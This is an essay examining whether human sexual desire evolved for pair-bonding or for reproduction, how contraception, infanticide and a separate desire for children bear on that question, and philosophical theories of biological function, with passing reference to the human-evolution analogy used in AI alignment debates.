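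In *Sexual Choice*, a chapter of the 1979 book, Symons drew a distinction that proponents of the bonding view had missed. Human desires evolved among people who nearly all married, but it doesn't follow that they evolved to strengthen marriages. Symons argued that they evolved to maximize reproductive success where nearly everyone was married, which could include taking an occasional opportunity for sex outside one's own marriage. He was struck by how persistently men desire new partners despite religion, law, expense and danger, even though most of them will never satisfy the desire. A sex drive that evolved purely to keep couples together would be unlikely to include such a persistent desire for new partners.

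He also thought that elders had probably arranged most first marriages in ancestral populations. Among the Muria of central India, arranged marriages were less likely to end in divorce than elopements, which would be surprising if mutual attraction were the main thing that kept couples together. According to Discover, a monogamous gibbon couple may go several years without sex, until the female has weaned her infant, so something other than sex must keep them together during that time.

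One reply is that couples exist everywhere. *What Are Couples Made of?*, a chapter on how people form unions, credits Edvard Westermarck, an early historian of marriage, with the argument that marriage customs would never have arisen without an evolved capacity to form and keep unions. This is probably true, but Symons could agree. He thought marriage was found everywhere, but doubted whether sexual desire evolved to support it.

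The gibbon comparison is also less foolish than he made it sound. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love* attributes the similarity between human couples and gibbon, marmoset and tamarin pairs to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Gibbons therefore can't show where human bonds came from, but they show that lasting pairs can evolve in a primate.

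A better answer to Symons is that the same person can desire new partners and still tend to bond with one. Many unfaithful spouses are devoted to their partners. Quinlan (2008) reviewed comparisons among primates and among human cultures, and found evidence that competition for mates and the need to provide for young both shaped human pair-bonds, perhaps to different degrees in different circumstances. Symons's evidence refutes the idea that sex evolved only to bond couples, but bonding could still be one function among several.

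### What sex does for a couple afterwards

If sex helps to maintain a bond, its effects should last at least until the next time. Andrea Meltzer and colleagues looked for such an effect in *Quantifying the Sexual Afterglow* (2017), using diaries from two studies of newlyweds, one of 96 couples and one of 118. Every night for up to 14 days, each spouse recorded whether they had had sex and rated their satisfaction with their sex life, partner, relationship and marriage from 1 to 7. They also answered questions about the quality of their marriage at the start of the study and four to six months later.

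The couples had sex on 4 of the 14 days on average. Sexual satisfaction stayed higher for about 48 hours after sex, and this afterglow appeared in both men and women. Marital satisfaction fell over the following months, as it often does among newlyweds, but it began higher and fell less steeply among spouses with a stronger afterglow. Meltzer and colleagues concluded that the afterglow is one way sex promotes pair-bonding.

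The result supports the bonding view, but less strongly than this conclusion suggests. The study measured lingering satisfaction with sex, which was only correlated with how the marriage fared. Spouses who were happier to begin with may have stayed satisfied with sex for longer, and the same happiness could have protected the marriage later.

In a follow-up by Olivia Breedin, Meltzer and colleagues, 576 married or partnered people kept diaries for 12 or 14 days. Dolan (2025), in *Science confirms the “sexual afterglow” is real*, reports that the reliable effect lasted about one day, half as long as in the earlier study of newlyweds. People with a stronger afterglow were also more satisfied with their relationship the next day.

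In another diary study, *Does It Feel Like Yesterday or Like It’s Been Forever?*, the number of days since a couple last had sex did not predict satisfaction with the relationship, but people were less satisfied on days when the last time felt further away. The lack of an effect for days may not count against the afterglow, because the researchers put both measures into the same statistical model. If the number of days affects satisfaction mostly by making sex feel distant, the model would assign the whole effect to the feeling and none to the days.

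In the follow-up study, the afterglow was stronger when the partner or both people had initiated sex than when only the person keeping the diary had. Breedin suggests that a partner's first move matters because it shows interest. The difference was modest, but it is some evidence that closeness is part of what many people want from sex, as well as a result of it.

### Bonds and children

Reproduction is still part of this explanation. *After the Honeymoon*, a study of love in newlyweds, notes in passing that biologists think pair-bonds evolved because they helped children survive. In Strassmann's scenario, a man's confidence in his paternity matters only because it leads him to care for the child. On this view, sex strengthened the bond, the bond kept two parents together, and two parents raised more surviving children than one.

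How far contraception interrupts this sequence depends on the couple. A couple who use condoms and already have two small children can complete nearly all of it, since sex may help keep them together, which benefits the children. A young couple on the pill may be maintaining a bond that will help them raise children ten years later. But a couple who choose sterilization before having any children can have fifty years of affectionate sex, and a much better marriage because of it, without raising anyone. Their sex still serves part of its evolved function by maintaining their bond, but the bond does not serve its own function of helping them raise children. The gap between what selection favoured and what people pursue therefore remains, but it occurs later in the sequence.

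## The view that the drive is aimed at reproduction and contraception diverts it

Arthur Schopenhauer, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, believed that people in love are working for the next generation, though they rarely think of themselves that way. In the chapter that a 2018 translation calls *Metaphysics of Sexual Love*, he argues that passionate love is real. La Rochefoucauld had compared it to ghosts, which everyone talks about and nobody has seen. Schopenhauer answers that poets could not have held people's interest in it for so long if it were alien to human nature.

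Schopenhauer then asks why love causes so much trouble. In an older translation in *Essays of Schopenhauer*, he complains that it takes up half the thoughts of the young, interrupts statesmen at their work and makes honest people deceitful. He answers that love affairs determine who will exist in the next generation and what those people will be like. He thinks nothing matters more to the species, even if the lovers themselves get little out of it.

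Schopenhauer thought that people act mostly for their own benefit, and that few would take on the trouble of reproducing for the sake of the species. In his view, nature therefore deceives them. A man imagines that union with a particular woman will make him happier than anything else could, so he serves the species while thinking he serves himself. Schopenhauer calls this illusion instinct, which makes a creature act as if it had a purpose in mind when it doesn't. Insects need instinct because they can't understand the purpose, and people need it because they wouldn't pursue that purpose with enough zeal even if they understood it.

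Schopenhauer's best evidence is how choosy people are about partners. He argues that a partner's beauty makes no difference to physical satisfaction as such, yet men give up fortune, honour and even life for one woman. He compares their care in choosing to that of the ichneumon wasp, which will face any labour or danger to find the right larva for its eggs. Symons later made a similar point about beauty without concluding that lovers have an unconscious aim.

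Schopenhauer got much of the detail wrong. He thought that children inherit their character from their father and their intellect from their mother, and that short men like tall women because their deviations from average height will cancel out in the child. He also thought that instinct serves the species, whereas biologists now explain most such traits by their benefit to the genes of individuals. These mistakes don't affect his central idea that someone can pursue private ends through a drive organized around something else.

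He also describes how such a drive can go wrong. The blowfly lays its eggs in rotting meat, where its maggots can feed. The flower of one species of arum smells of decay, so flies lay their eggs there too. It seems natural to say that the smell has misled the fly, because the point of the egg-laying was to feed the maggots. On this reading, a couple using a condom are like the fly on the arum, except that the couple use the condom deliberately.

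Schopenhauer makes two claims about when love ends, and contraception bears on both. He claims that love ceases when a woman's barrenness defeats its purpose. If this were generally true, it would be strong evidence that the drive depends on whether conception is possible, but many couples go on desiring each other after menopause, late in pregnancy or on the pill. He also claims that love fades once its purpose has been achieved, and uses this to explain why Theseus deserts Ariadne and why Petrarch would have stopped writing poems if he had won the woman he wrote them about. On his view the purpose should be a child, but in these examples passion ends when the man wins the woman, before anyone knows whether she will conceive. If passion cools after intercourse whether or not a child is on the way, the cooling depends on intercourse rather than conception.

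### Turke's version

Schopenhauer could say that lovers serve a purpose because he believed that a "will to live", expressed in the whole species, had that purpose. An evolutionary anthropologist has only natural selection in place of this will. Natural selection has no purposes, so the anthropologist must explain the drive's aim in some other way.

Alexander (1990), in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, locates the reproductive aim in what the mechanisms of the mind were built to do. He assumes that selection designed them so that an organism tends to maximize its fitness "in the environments of history". People's actual goals can be several steps away from reproduction. For example, someone may seek status, which may go with power, which may go with wealth, which may go with the resources needed to raise children. That person might vehemently deny wanting reproductive success,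 and Alexander would not count this against his view. He argues that people are reproductive machines if evolutionary biology is right, and complains that psychologists have tended to see them as happiness machines and physiologists as survival machines.

Paul Turke, the anthropologist whom Symons was answering, defended a similar position in *Which Humans Behave Adaptively, and Why Does It Matter?* (1990). As Symons reports it, Turke held that people have a high-level mechanism, which he called consciousness, that combines information from more specialized mechanisms to imagine possible courses of events. He held that it evolved to cope with the new social situations that culture keeps producing. This would explain how people can behave adaptively in conditions their ancestors never met, such as when they get out of the way of trucks without having evolved a mechanism specifically for detecting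 them.

Turke also used field studies in which behaviour seemed to serve reproduction. Napoleon Chagnon had found that among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than other men their age. J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook had compared Tibetan marriages in which one woman has several husbands with other Tibetan marriages, and concluded that sharing a wife promotes fitness in certain conditions. Turke allowed that novel environments can also produce behaviour that does not serve fitness, which he described as potentially "off track".

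Small modern families are the obvious case, and Turke had already proposed an explanation for them in *Evolution and the Demand for Children* (1989). In pre-industrial societies, relatives share the time and expense of raising a child. In industrial societies, people see less of their relatives, so parents bear nearly all of both, and money only partly makes up for the missing help. Couples who expect little help have fewer children, so the same person might have a large family in a village with many relatives nearby but only one child in a city.

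This is a better theory than the claim that contraception blocks reproduction, because it explains why people would want to use contraception. It also makes the pill less important. Turke's theory is that couples limit their families because they have lost the help of relatives, and they use contraceptives to do it.

### What "diverted" adds to "no longer works"

Everyone in this debate agrees that sexual desire used to produce more children than it does now. To call the drive *diverted* is to make three further claims:

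1. The drive has a direction, and reproduction is where it leads.
2. The obstacle lies outside the drive and is recent.
3. If someone removed the obstacle, the old result would return.

Contraception seems external to the sex drive, since a condom is not part of anyone's sexual desire and the pill is very new by evolutionary standards. But people choose contraception, and many go to some trouble to get it, so it is external only to the part of them that does not want it. People can deliberately obstruct their own desires, as when a tired man sets an alarm clock that he will resent in the morning. The sex drive could likewise lead towards conception while a person's plans for the year prevent it.

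Turke can't easily separate the drive from the planning part of the mind in this way. He thought the function of that part was to keep behaviour adaptive in new conditions, and people use it when they decide to use contraception. He could reply that their planning follows an old rule, under which having few relatives nearby means a bad time for a baby. The obstacle would then be the loss of relatives, which is outside the person. This reply is hard to reconcile with Alexander's view that the human mind evolved mainly in response to other people, and that the environment of human behaviour has therefore changed less since the Pleistocene than others often assume.

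The claim that births would return without contraception is ambiguous. It could mean that if couples kept having as much sex as they do now and every contraceptive stopped working, there would be many more births. This follows from the physiology of conception, and someone who thinks that people only ever wanted sex would predict it too, so it is not evidence about what the drive is aimed at.

A more interesting version of this view is that people would choose to have large families again. Taking away the pill would be a poor test of this, because couples who wanted two children would probably abstain more often or find another method. We would have to remove whatever made them want only two. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) propose that fertility falls because evolved mechanisms interact with specific changes in the economy and public health. If so, contraception is again only part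 of the obstacle. However, Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, argued that high-status men would still father more children if not for contraception and monogamy.

The remaining claim, about direction, distinguishes this reading from the view that people wanted sex and never offspring. An adaptation executor could stop producing children when it met a new external obstacle, and start again once the obstacle was gone, without ever having been aimed at children. A river has a direction in a weak sense. If engineers divert it into a canal, the water no longer reaches the sea, but it was only ever running downhill. The claim that the sex drive is aimed at reproduction must therefore mean more than that sex used to result in babies.

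### Symons's reply and the case of the heart

Symons objected to "off track" because he found no goal of maximizing fitness in the design of the human mind. Natural selection, which designed the mind, has no intentions, so he concluded that fitness maximizing exists "neither in the design nor in the designer". Someone who believed that a creator wanted people to go forth and multiply could still describe childless couples as off track.

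This is a good objection to any view that requires something to want the children. It applies to Schopenhauer if we remove the will of the species, because the lovers would then have nobody to serve. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that people slip into such views because reasoning about purposes is so easy, and they report that even physicists say a muon "wants to decay". The slip is especially easy in evolutionary biology, because selection works through a kind of feedback that looks like the pursuit of a goal.

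Turke's side can still answer that a thing can be for something without anyone wanting that result. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood, which is why doctors can say it has failed, whereas a stone that doesn't pump blood hasn't failed at anything. The heart contains no instruction to pump, and the answer doesn't require a designer who wanted it to, only that hearts exist today because our ancestors' hearts pumped. In the same sense, sexual desire could be for reproduction in a couple who will never have children.

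Symons cannot easily reject this view, because he relies on the same idea of function. He writes that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, and that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it does any good now. He also warns against judging a trait's function by counting offspring. Even if fever evolved to fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children, because they were the most ill to begin with. By the same reasoning, a low birth rate is not evidence against the view that sexual desire is for reproduction.

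But he rejected a track for maximizing fitness in general. He accepted that each mechanism has some specific function, such as pumping blood. The example of the heart therefore helps Turke only if Turke makes a narrower claim, such as that sexual desire evolved because it led to conception. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, though someone who thinks sex also evolved to bond couples would add a second function.

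The comparison with the heart also shows that "diverted" is a poor description of what contraception does. In carbon monoxide poisoning, the heart may pump perfectly well while the body runs short of oxygen, because the gas has taken the oxygen's place in the blood. Similarly, a couple on the pill desire each other and have intercourse, but there is no egg to fertilize. The equivalent of a failing heart would be a loss of desire. Since the pill can stop one effect of desire without changing the desire itself, it is hard to see how it diverts the drive.

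### Where the dispute makes predictions

Part of the dispute is only about words. Alexander and Symons agree that selection shaped human desires in past environments and that people don't consciously try to maximize their fitness. If one says the sex drive is aimed at reproduction, meaning that reproduction is its function, and the other says it isn't, meaning that reproduction isn't its goal, they don't disagree about anything an experiment could detect. The philosophical question of which facts make a desire a desire for one thing rather than another is real, but more data on birth rates won't answer it.

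Other parts of this view can be tested. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some parts of the mind do seek goals, by means of feedback. A thermostat works this way. If someone opens a window, it turns the heating on until the room is warm again. A sex drive aimed at conception in this sense should respond when people know that conception is blocked. They might lose interest in protected sex, for instance, or feel a growing urge to stop using condoms. A drive that has reproduction only as its function need not respond at all, just as the blowfly that lays its eggs on an arum doesn't come back to check on its maggots.

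Turke's claim about the planner concerns the whole person, and it is harder to test than it seems. Symons argues that the field studies did not test it. The Crooks explained Tibetan marriages by conditions that included farming estates, monasteries, landlords and taxes, none of which had existed long enough to shape the human mind. Symons doubts that, if the marriages had turned out to reduce fitness, the Crooks would have concluded that people lack a disposition to learn adaptively. He makes a similar complaint about the general claim that human behaviour is surprisingly adaptive and so must come from something close to a fitness maximizer. However adaptively people behaved, one could say that their minds contained machinery for behaving exactly that adaptively.

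He also finds it odd to call this machinery consciousness. Those who believed in the machinery usually denied that people consciously strive for fitness, and some argued that people strive for it more successfully when they are unaware of doing so.

His criticism is fair as applied to the general claim but less so to Turke's account of small families, which could be shown to be false. If couples have fewer children because they expect little help from relatives, couples with willing grandparents nearby should have more children than similar couples without them, even when both can get contraceptives easily. Researchers would have to account for people who want large families choosing to live near their parents. A positive result would show that people's decisions about children still respond to something that mattered to their ancestors' fitness, but not that sexual desire is involved, because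 couples might have just as much sex wherever the grandparents lived.

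## The view that wanting children is a separate desire

Turke's account of small families hardly needs sexual desire at all, since it concerns decisions about children. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, makes a similar separation the basis of a reply to the whole contraception example. He argues that a desire for sex could never have kept people reproducing by itself. A human newborn needs years of care, and neglect alone is enough to kill it, so people who wanted sex and nothing else would have left very few descendants. He concludes that selection produced at least three desires, each of them for its own sake:

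1. a desire to have sex
2. a desire to have children
3. a desire to look after and protect children, including other people's

On this view, people balance these desires against each other and against everything else they want, and contraception helps them do so. A couple who use condoms until they can afford a bigger flat, or who stop at two children because they want to look after both well, are acting on their desire for children and their concern for those children's welfare.

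Figures on child deaths support Sotala's premise. Hill, Hurtado and Walker interviewed the Hiwi of the Venezuelan plains about births and deaths in their families for *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (2007). Before the Hiwi made peaceful contact with other Venezuelans in 1960, only a little over 60 percent of children lived to age ten, even though adults were feeding and guarding most of them.

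But the premise doesn't establish all three desires. If sex produces a baby and care keeps it alive, the desires for sex and to care for children would have been enough. We can explain why a female gorilla mates and later nurses her infant without assuming that she wanted one beforehand. Wanting children in advance makes a difference mainly in a species that knows how to have or avoid them. So the desire to have children, which matters most for contraception, needs separate evidence.

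### Family limits before contraceptives

*AGI Ruin* dates the break between human behaviour and reproduction to the arrival of modern technology, including contraception. Sotala objects that people could limit their families long before that, by abortion or by killing or abandoning newborns. Laughlin (1994), in *Pre- and Perinatal Anthropology III*, points out that most societies value children highly, yet many of them have traditional ways of controlling births and ending pregnancies.

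Sotala takes his figures on infanticide from a survey of childhood across cultures by the anthropologist David Lancy. According to Lancy, the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children to a family and left any others in the jungle. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study (38 percent) ended in infanticide.

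The Ayoreo figure is unusually good evidence about one people, but it may not be typical. Daly and Wilson, in *Killing Children*, write that ethnographies often describe when a society permits infanticide but seldom give numbers. They call the Ayoreo study, by Bugos and McCarthy, "the outstanding exception". Ayoreo women commonly had several short affairs before settling into a lasting union, and they often buried the babies of those affairs straight after birth. Yet the same mothers anguished over sick babies and beamed when someone called their babies beautiful. The practice seems to have depended more on when and with whom a woman had a child than on whether she wanted any.

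The Ache can't have killed a fifth of their children as newborns. Hill and Hurtado studied them too, and the Hiwi paper compares the two peoples. Before contact, about 20 percent of Hiwi infants died in their first year from all causes, and the Ache rate was significantly lower. If Lancy's total for the Ache is right, some of the victims were older, and killing an older child is a poor parallel to using a condom.

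The baby's sex also mattered. The Hiwi killed about 12 percent of girls in their first year but only about 3 percent of boys. Hill and colleagues report that African foragers practise infanticide much less, and they suspect a real cultural difference. Nancy Howell's figure for the !Kung of southern Africa is about 1 percent of births. At that rate, infanticide can have had almost no effect on average family size.

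Foragers have small families partly for bodily reasons. Women who nurse for years often don't ovulate during much of that time, and Hiwi women became pregnant only about once every three or four years. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy told Nautilus that in the past a woman without enough social support would not have been well fed enough to conceive. This weakens Sotala's argument that foragers have fewer children than farmers because they want fewer. They may well want fewer, since children burden people who move camp but can help farmers weed their fields. But we can't tell from the number of children they have how much of the difference comes from preference.

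The infanticide evidence does show that, long before the pill, people could have sex without raising every child that resulted, and that some chose to. Quillette's *The Tragedy of the Unwanted Child* (2018) quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on Bahimi, a Yanomamo woman who was pregnant when his fieldwork began. She was still nursing an older child when she gave birth to a boy. She killed him at birth and told Chagnon in tears that she had no choice. Her tears suggest that she wanted more than sex, but if her desire for children had been unlimited, she would have tried to keep both. Her grief fits Sotala's picture of someone weighing one thing she cares about against another.

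Hrdy also observes that infanticide often happens before the mother has begun to nurse or bond with the baby. If so, the desire to care for a particular child grows strong only after contact with it. Wanting to care for children and wanting to have them would then be different desires, as Sotala says. A woman might feel little for a newborn she had not wanted and be devoted to the same baby a month later.

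Sotala goes further and suggests that people weigh these things today as they always have. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea that wealth is returning people from the habits of farmers to those of foragers. Small modern families would then be the normal result of an old mechanism. This is much harder to accept. One survey of foraging societies linked their willingness to commit infanticide to the difficulty of carrying more than one small child between camps, and a couple with a car and a double pushchair don't have that difficulty. The suggestion is also hard to test, because if the weights can shift with culture and circumstances, almost any birth rate is compatible with an unchanged mechanism. And even an unchanged mechanism can have new results, since the old desires now lead to fewer and fewer children, as the AI researcher Leo Gao told Sotala in a debate about what the example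 means for AI.

### Wanting a child beforehand

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which a laboratory combines egg and sperm outside the body, is the reverse of contraception, since it lets people conceive without having sex. The essay *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that IVF shows most people want children and not just sex, since the treatment offers pregnancy without the pleasure of sex. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight adds that people freeze their eggs and sperm, go through difficult fertility treatments and adopt at great cost.

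The misery many couples feel about being infertile is the best evidence that the desire for children is distinct from the desire for sex. Infertile couples can have sex without contraception or the risk of pregnancy, so they would have no reason to mind being infertile if they wanted only sex. The same couple may spend their twenties preventing conception and their late thirties paying a clinic to help them conceive, and their desire for sex need not have changed during those years.

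These people try hardest, so they don't show how common the desire is. Sotala cites a 2022 poll in which 22 percent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, and infers that the other 78 percent have or want them. That is a little generous, because the 78 percent includes parents who never intended to have children and may include people who hadn't made up their minds. But the figure is consistent with the desire being very common. *‘They are my future’* (Ganle, Apolot and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 10,718 American women in which about 60 percent wanted a baby, with hardly any difference between women with and without disabilities.

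Their own study took place in northern Ghana, where people often assume that disabled women are asexual and have no interest in motherhood. They interviewed 77 women with disabilities, including blindness, deafness and epilepsy. All but four said they wanted children. Nearly half had never married, and some were childless, so the wish was not just affection for a child they already had. But the interviews can't show where the wish came from, because the region had a fertility rate of 6.6 children per woman, and a woman there could lose her marriage or her family's respect if she had no children.

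Some people describe wanting a child as more like an appetite than a judgement. The Finnish sociologist Anna Rotkirch has studied women's written accounts of what Finns call baby fever, a longing for a baby that can be sudden and physical and doesn't always suit the woman's plans. These accounts matter because the longing they describe is hard to explain by social pressure or planning for old age. But the women chose to write about the feeling, so their accounts can't show how common it is.

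If selection produced a desire for children, we might expect people to differ in it partly because of their genes. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of their variable ones, so if identical twins are more alike in how many children they have, genes are probably part of the reason. In 1999 Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Lee Rodgers and Kaare Christensen studied Danish twins and found that genes did influence fertility, and that the size of the influence differed between men and women and between generations.

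This does not show that people inherit a desire for children. Twins could have families of similar size because they inherit similar fertility, or a similar temperament that leads both to marry young. A similar sex drive could also explain the resemblance, at least where contraception is rare. Once contraception is common, a strong sex drive leads less directly to a large family, and the desire for children should account for more of the difference in family size between people. To the extent that this desire is heritable, selection should now favour it more strongly.

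Culture could also produce much of the desire. dynomight remarks that parents tend to raise their children to want children in turn, and doubts that someone who grew up where babies were "gauche" would want them as much. A person who learned to want a family still has a family as a goal, but Sotala claims that selection produced the desire. Evidence that people want children now can't establish that without a way to separate what they inherited from what they learned.

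### What people want children for

The psychologist Warren Miller's framework helps in interpreting this evidence because it separates motivations, desires and intentions. As Ganle and colleagues explain, a *motivation* is a disposition to react well or badly to the prospect of having a child, and it may lie dormant for years until circumstances arouse it. A *desire* is what someone wishes for, and it becomes an *intention* once the person has considered their circumstances and made a decision. Someone can therefore desire a child but intend not to have one this year.

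Whether a person uses contraception depends on what they intend. If we know only that a woman is taking the pill, we know that she intends not to conceive this month, but not whether she desires a child.

Sotala says that people want children for their own sake. Asking people for their reasons can test this to some extent. Wang and Feng (2026), in *Psychological fertility motivations and short-term fertility plans among partnered Chinese adults*, analysed survey answers from 10,671 married or cohabiting people aged 22 to 49. Respondents rated nine reasons for having children from 1 to 5. The happiness of having children around averaged 4.09, help in old age 3.58, continuing the family line 3.37 and financial help for the family 2.81.

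The survey also asked whether people planned to have a child within two years. About 52 percent of childless respondents did, compared with 14 percent of those with one child and 5 percent of those with two or more. Childless people who gave more weight to the joy of children were somewhat more likely to be planning one, by about 2.7 percentage points for each standard deviation. Among parents, there was no clear link between that motive and plans for another child. Parents who cared more about practical and traditional reasons, such as support in old age and the family line, were more likely to plan another child, while childless people who cared more about them were less likely to plan a first.

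Wang and Feng suggest that a first child satisfies much of the emotional need, and that each further child adds to the family's security. The evidence for the emotional part is weak, because the difference between parents and childless people was no longer statistically significant in the smaller sample for which survey weights were available. The survey also compares different people at one time, so it can't show whether anyone's motives change after a birth.

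If the idea is right, it would help explain why many people want two children and no more. dynomight seems to overlook this possibility when arguing that most people in the West could have more children if they cared more about parenting. Perhaps they could, but their desire for children may already be satisfied, as hunger is after a meal.

The practical reasons are a problem for Sotala's phrase "for its own sake". Someone who has a second child as insurance against a poor old age wants the child at least partly as a means, and a good pension might serve the same purpose. The women in Ghana gave reasons of both kinds. They spoke of the joy of motherhood, but also of a husband who might leave, of having nobody to care for them later, and of proving that a disabled woman could be a mother. People could have children for practical reasons like these even if selection had not produced a special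 desire for children, since ordinary foresight and a fear of poverty would be enough. Even so, having children is a goal for such a person, separate from sex, and the reading of contraception requires only that.

### Sperm banks and replaced DNA

The main reply, which extends Pinker's point about sperm banks, is that people who truly wanted to reproduce would behave very differently. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* observes that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, when one might expect donors to pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for the chance to donate. Most tyrants in history had the power to father thousands of children and didn't try.

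A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* estimates how many potential offspring men give up by not donating sperm. In Britain, where sperm donors are scarce, a man could father hundreds of children through a clinic or by private arrangement for little more than the cost of travel. Most men have one or two, so donating would increase their offspring about a hundredfold or more, or by over 10,000 percent. By comparison, the gene variants that let adults digest milk spread through human populations with an advantage of about 5 percent, which the commenter describes as the largest such advantage yet found. dynomight mentions a Dutch donor who may have a thousand biological children, but hardly anyone envies him.

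This is a strong objection to the view that people try to spread their genes. It also counts against the essay the commenter was answering, which called people "pretty well aligned" with spreading their genes because so many choose to have families.

The rarity of sperm donation doesn't count against Sotala's list of desires. Donating sperm doesn't involve sex with a partner, and the donor usually doesn't bring up the resulting children. A man who wanted sex, a family and the chance to look after his children would get none of these from a clinic, so Sotala should expect few volunteers. But Sotala does need to be more exact about the desire to have children. If it were a desire to produce biological children, donation would satisfy it with very little effort. Since so few men are interested, the desire is probably to have children in one's life. Some men may find donation embarrassing or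 worry about being contacted in twenty years, but it is hard to believe that this would stop so many of them if they strongly wanted to produce biological children.

The supplement's other argument, that parents would come to welcome a treatment replacing all their children's DNA, works similarly. It is an odd objection to Sotala, because the supplement grants that people like having children, which is most of what he says. The parents in the story already love their son or daughter, so accepting the treatment shows only that they care more about this child's health than about its genes. They might still have originally wanted a child who was genetically related to them.

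Many people do seem to want a biological child. Couples often go through several rounds of IVF before they consider adopting. They may want the pregnancy or a newborn, or find adoption slow and uncertain, but some say plainly that they want the child to be biologically theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits. They are more sceptical of anyone who claims to care about genes as such, and suspect that such people are often trying to beat the competition. Some couples use donated sperm, and the man brings up a child who has none of his genes, which gives some support to the view that family matters more. Most people probably want a family and would prefer a biological one, though this preference varies in strength and they can often set it aside.

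A reader of dynomight's essay suggests a good test of whether people want children or only the feelings that children bring. Many people would accept a snack that tasted of chocolate and had no calories, and few are shocked by sex without conception, but a pill that supplied the emotions of parenthood without a child sounds deeply wrong. This is one reader's intuition, and people might feel differently if such a pill existed. If the intuition holds up, people want children themselves and not just the feelings.

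The remaining disagreement is about what selection was selecting for. Sotala illustrates his answer with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which 120 of the 200 copies of a colour gene are the pale version and 80 are the dark. All the moths with two pale copies look pale enough to breed, as do three-quarters of those with one copy of each and half of those with two dark copies. If every chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the two versions, and the pale version rises from 60 to 67.5 percent of all copies. Sotala thinks it would be strange to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, since the breeder was selecting for pale moths and fitness measures how strong that selection was.

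In the same way, Sotala argues, selection favoured people who wanted children and cared for them, and many people still do both. On this description nothing has gone wrong. dynomight disagrees, insisting that selection works on reproductive success alone. If someone who is brilliant at making attractive people laugh never reproduces, the genes behind that talent are not passed on. The comparison with a breeder is also misleading in one respect, because a breeder, unlike selection, has a colour in mind. Pale moths do well when tree bark is pale and dark ones do well when soot has blackened it, but in both periods the better-hidden moths leave more young. That is a good reason to say that selection favours whatever spreads genes, and to treat any particular desire as a product of selection. The sperm banks therefore do show a large gap between what selection favours and what people pursue,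 and Sotala's claim that nothing has broken is too strong. His claim that people want children as well as sex is unaffected, because it never depended on their wanting to spread their genes.

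## What makes a drive aimed at one thing and not another

To settle whether sexual desire is aimed at reproduction, Symons and Turke would have needed an account of what makes a desire be for one thing and not another. Philosophers have been working on such an account since the 1980s, and much of their discussion has been about the example of a frog.

### The frog's target

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes. Where frogs evolved, such things were often flies, which nourished them. A state in the frog's brain responds to the passing object and triggers the tongue. Philosophers ask whether that state represents a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing. The answer determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that swallows a lead pellet flicked past it has made a mistake if its target was food, but not if its target was any small dark moving thing.

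Many philosophers try to explain what a mental state, such as a drive, is aimed at by its function, an approach called teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains Jerry Fodor's argument that this can't work. If flies and small dark moving things always went together in a frog's habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, so we can describe the function of the snapping either way.

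The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so the heart is for pumping. This reply works when one feature contributed nothing. In the frog's case both contributed, since the frog got its food by snapping at small dark things. In a hypothetical example with more steps, from Karen Neander, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then climb to higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture, grows healthier and leaves more young. The gene spreads because of all these effects, so each could arguably count as its function.

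Sexual desire raises the same problem. Intercourse, conception and perhaps a bond between the parents all helped the desire to spread, so we need a reason to pick one of them as its target. Any theory that starts from function also needs a reason to stop before the final result, which is more copies of the genes. Selection preserved thirst and the fear of heights for that same result, so a theory that didn't stop earlier would wrongly imply that a thirsty person wants to spread genes.

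### Millikan's hoverflies

Ruth Millikan uses the conditions under which a mechanism succeeded in the past to decide what it is aimed at. The frog's prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the state in the frog's brain represents frog food, so swallowing a pellet is a mistake.

A case about mating appears in Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). Male hoverflies hover in one spot and dart after passing females, so readily that they also chase pebbles, distant birds and midges. A male doesn't fly straight at his target. He turns to intercept it, by an angle that depends on the target's image on his retina:

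*turn = angle of the image from the centre − one-tenth of its angular velocity ± 180°*

If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, he should turn by 60 − 10 − 180 = −130 degrees, or 130 degrees in the opposite direction. The formula works because females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed.

The male hoverfly seems to follow the rule "chase anything that makes an image of about the right size". Millikan calls this the overkill rule and denies that following it is one of his biological purposes, because no hoverfly ever had descendants as a result of chasing birds. His purposes are to turn by the formula and, by doing so, to follow the rule "If you see a female, catch it". He can have this second purpose even if he hardly ever succeeds, just as a sperm's tail is for reaching an egg even though very few sperm reach one.

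There are two ways to apply this to people. One is to say that sexual desire helped our ancestors to reproduce only when they had sex with someone who could conceive or father a child. A couple on the pill then resemble a hoverfly chasing a bird. Everything inside them is working properly, but a condition their ancestors' success depended on is missing. This application of the theories comes closest to the view that the drive is aimed at reproduction.

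But the hoverfly's rule ends with catching the female. It doesn't include fertilizing her eggs, although a male who caught females and never fertilized any would have left no descendants. Millikan explains in a footnote that the rule belongs to the most immediate explanation of what the turning mechanism does. Turning brings the male to the female, and other parts of him are responsible for fertilization. If sexual desire is like the turning mechanism, its purpose is to bring about intercourse, and contracepted sex fulfils it.

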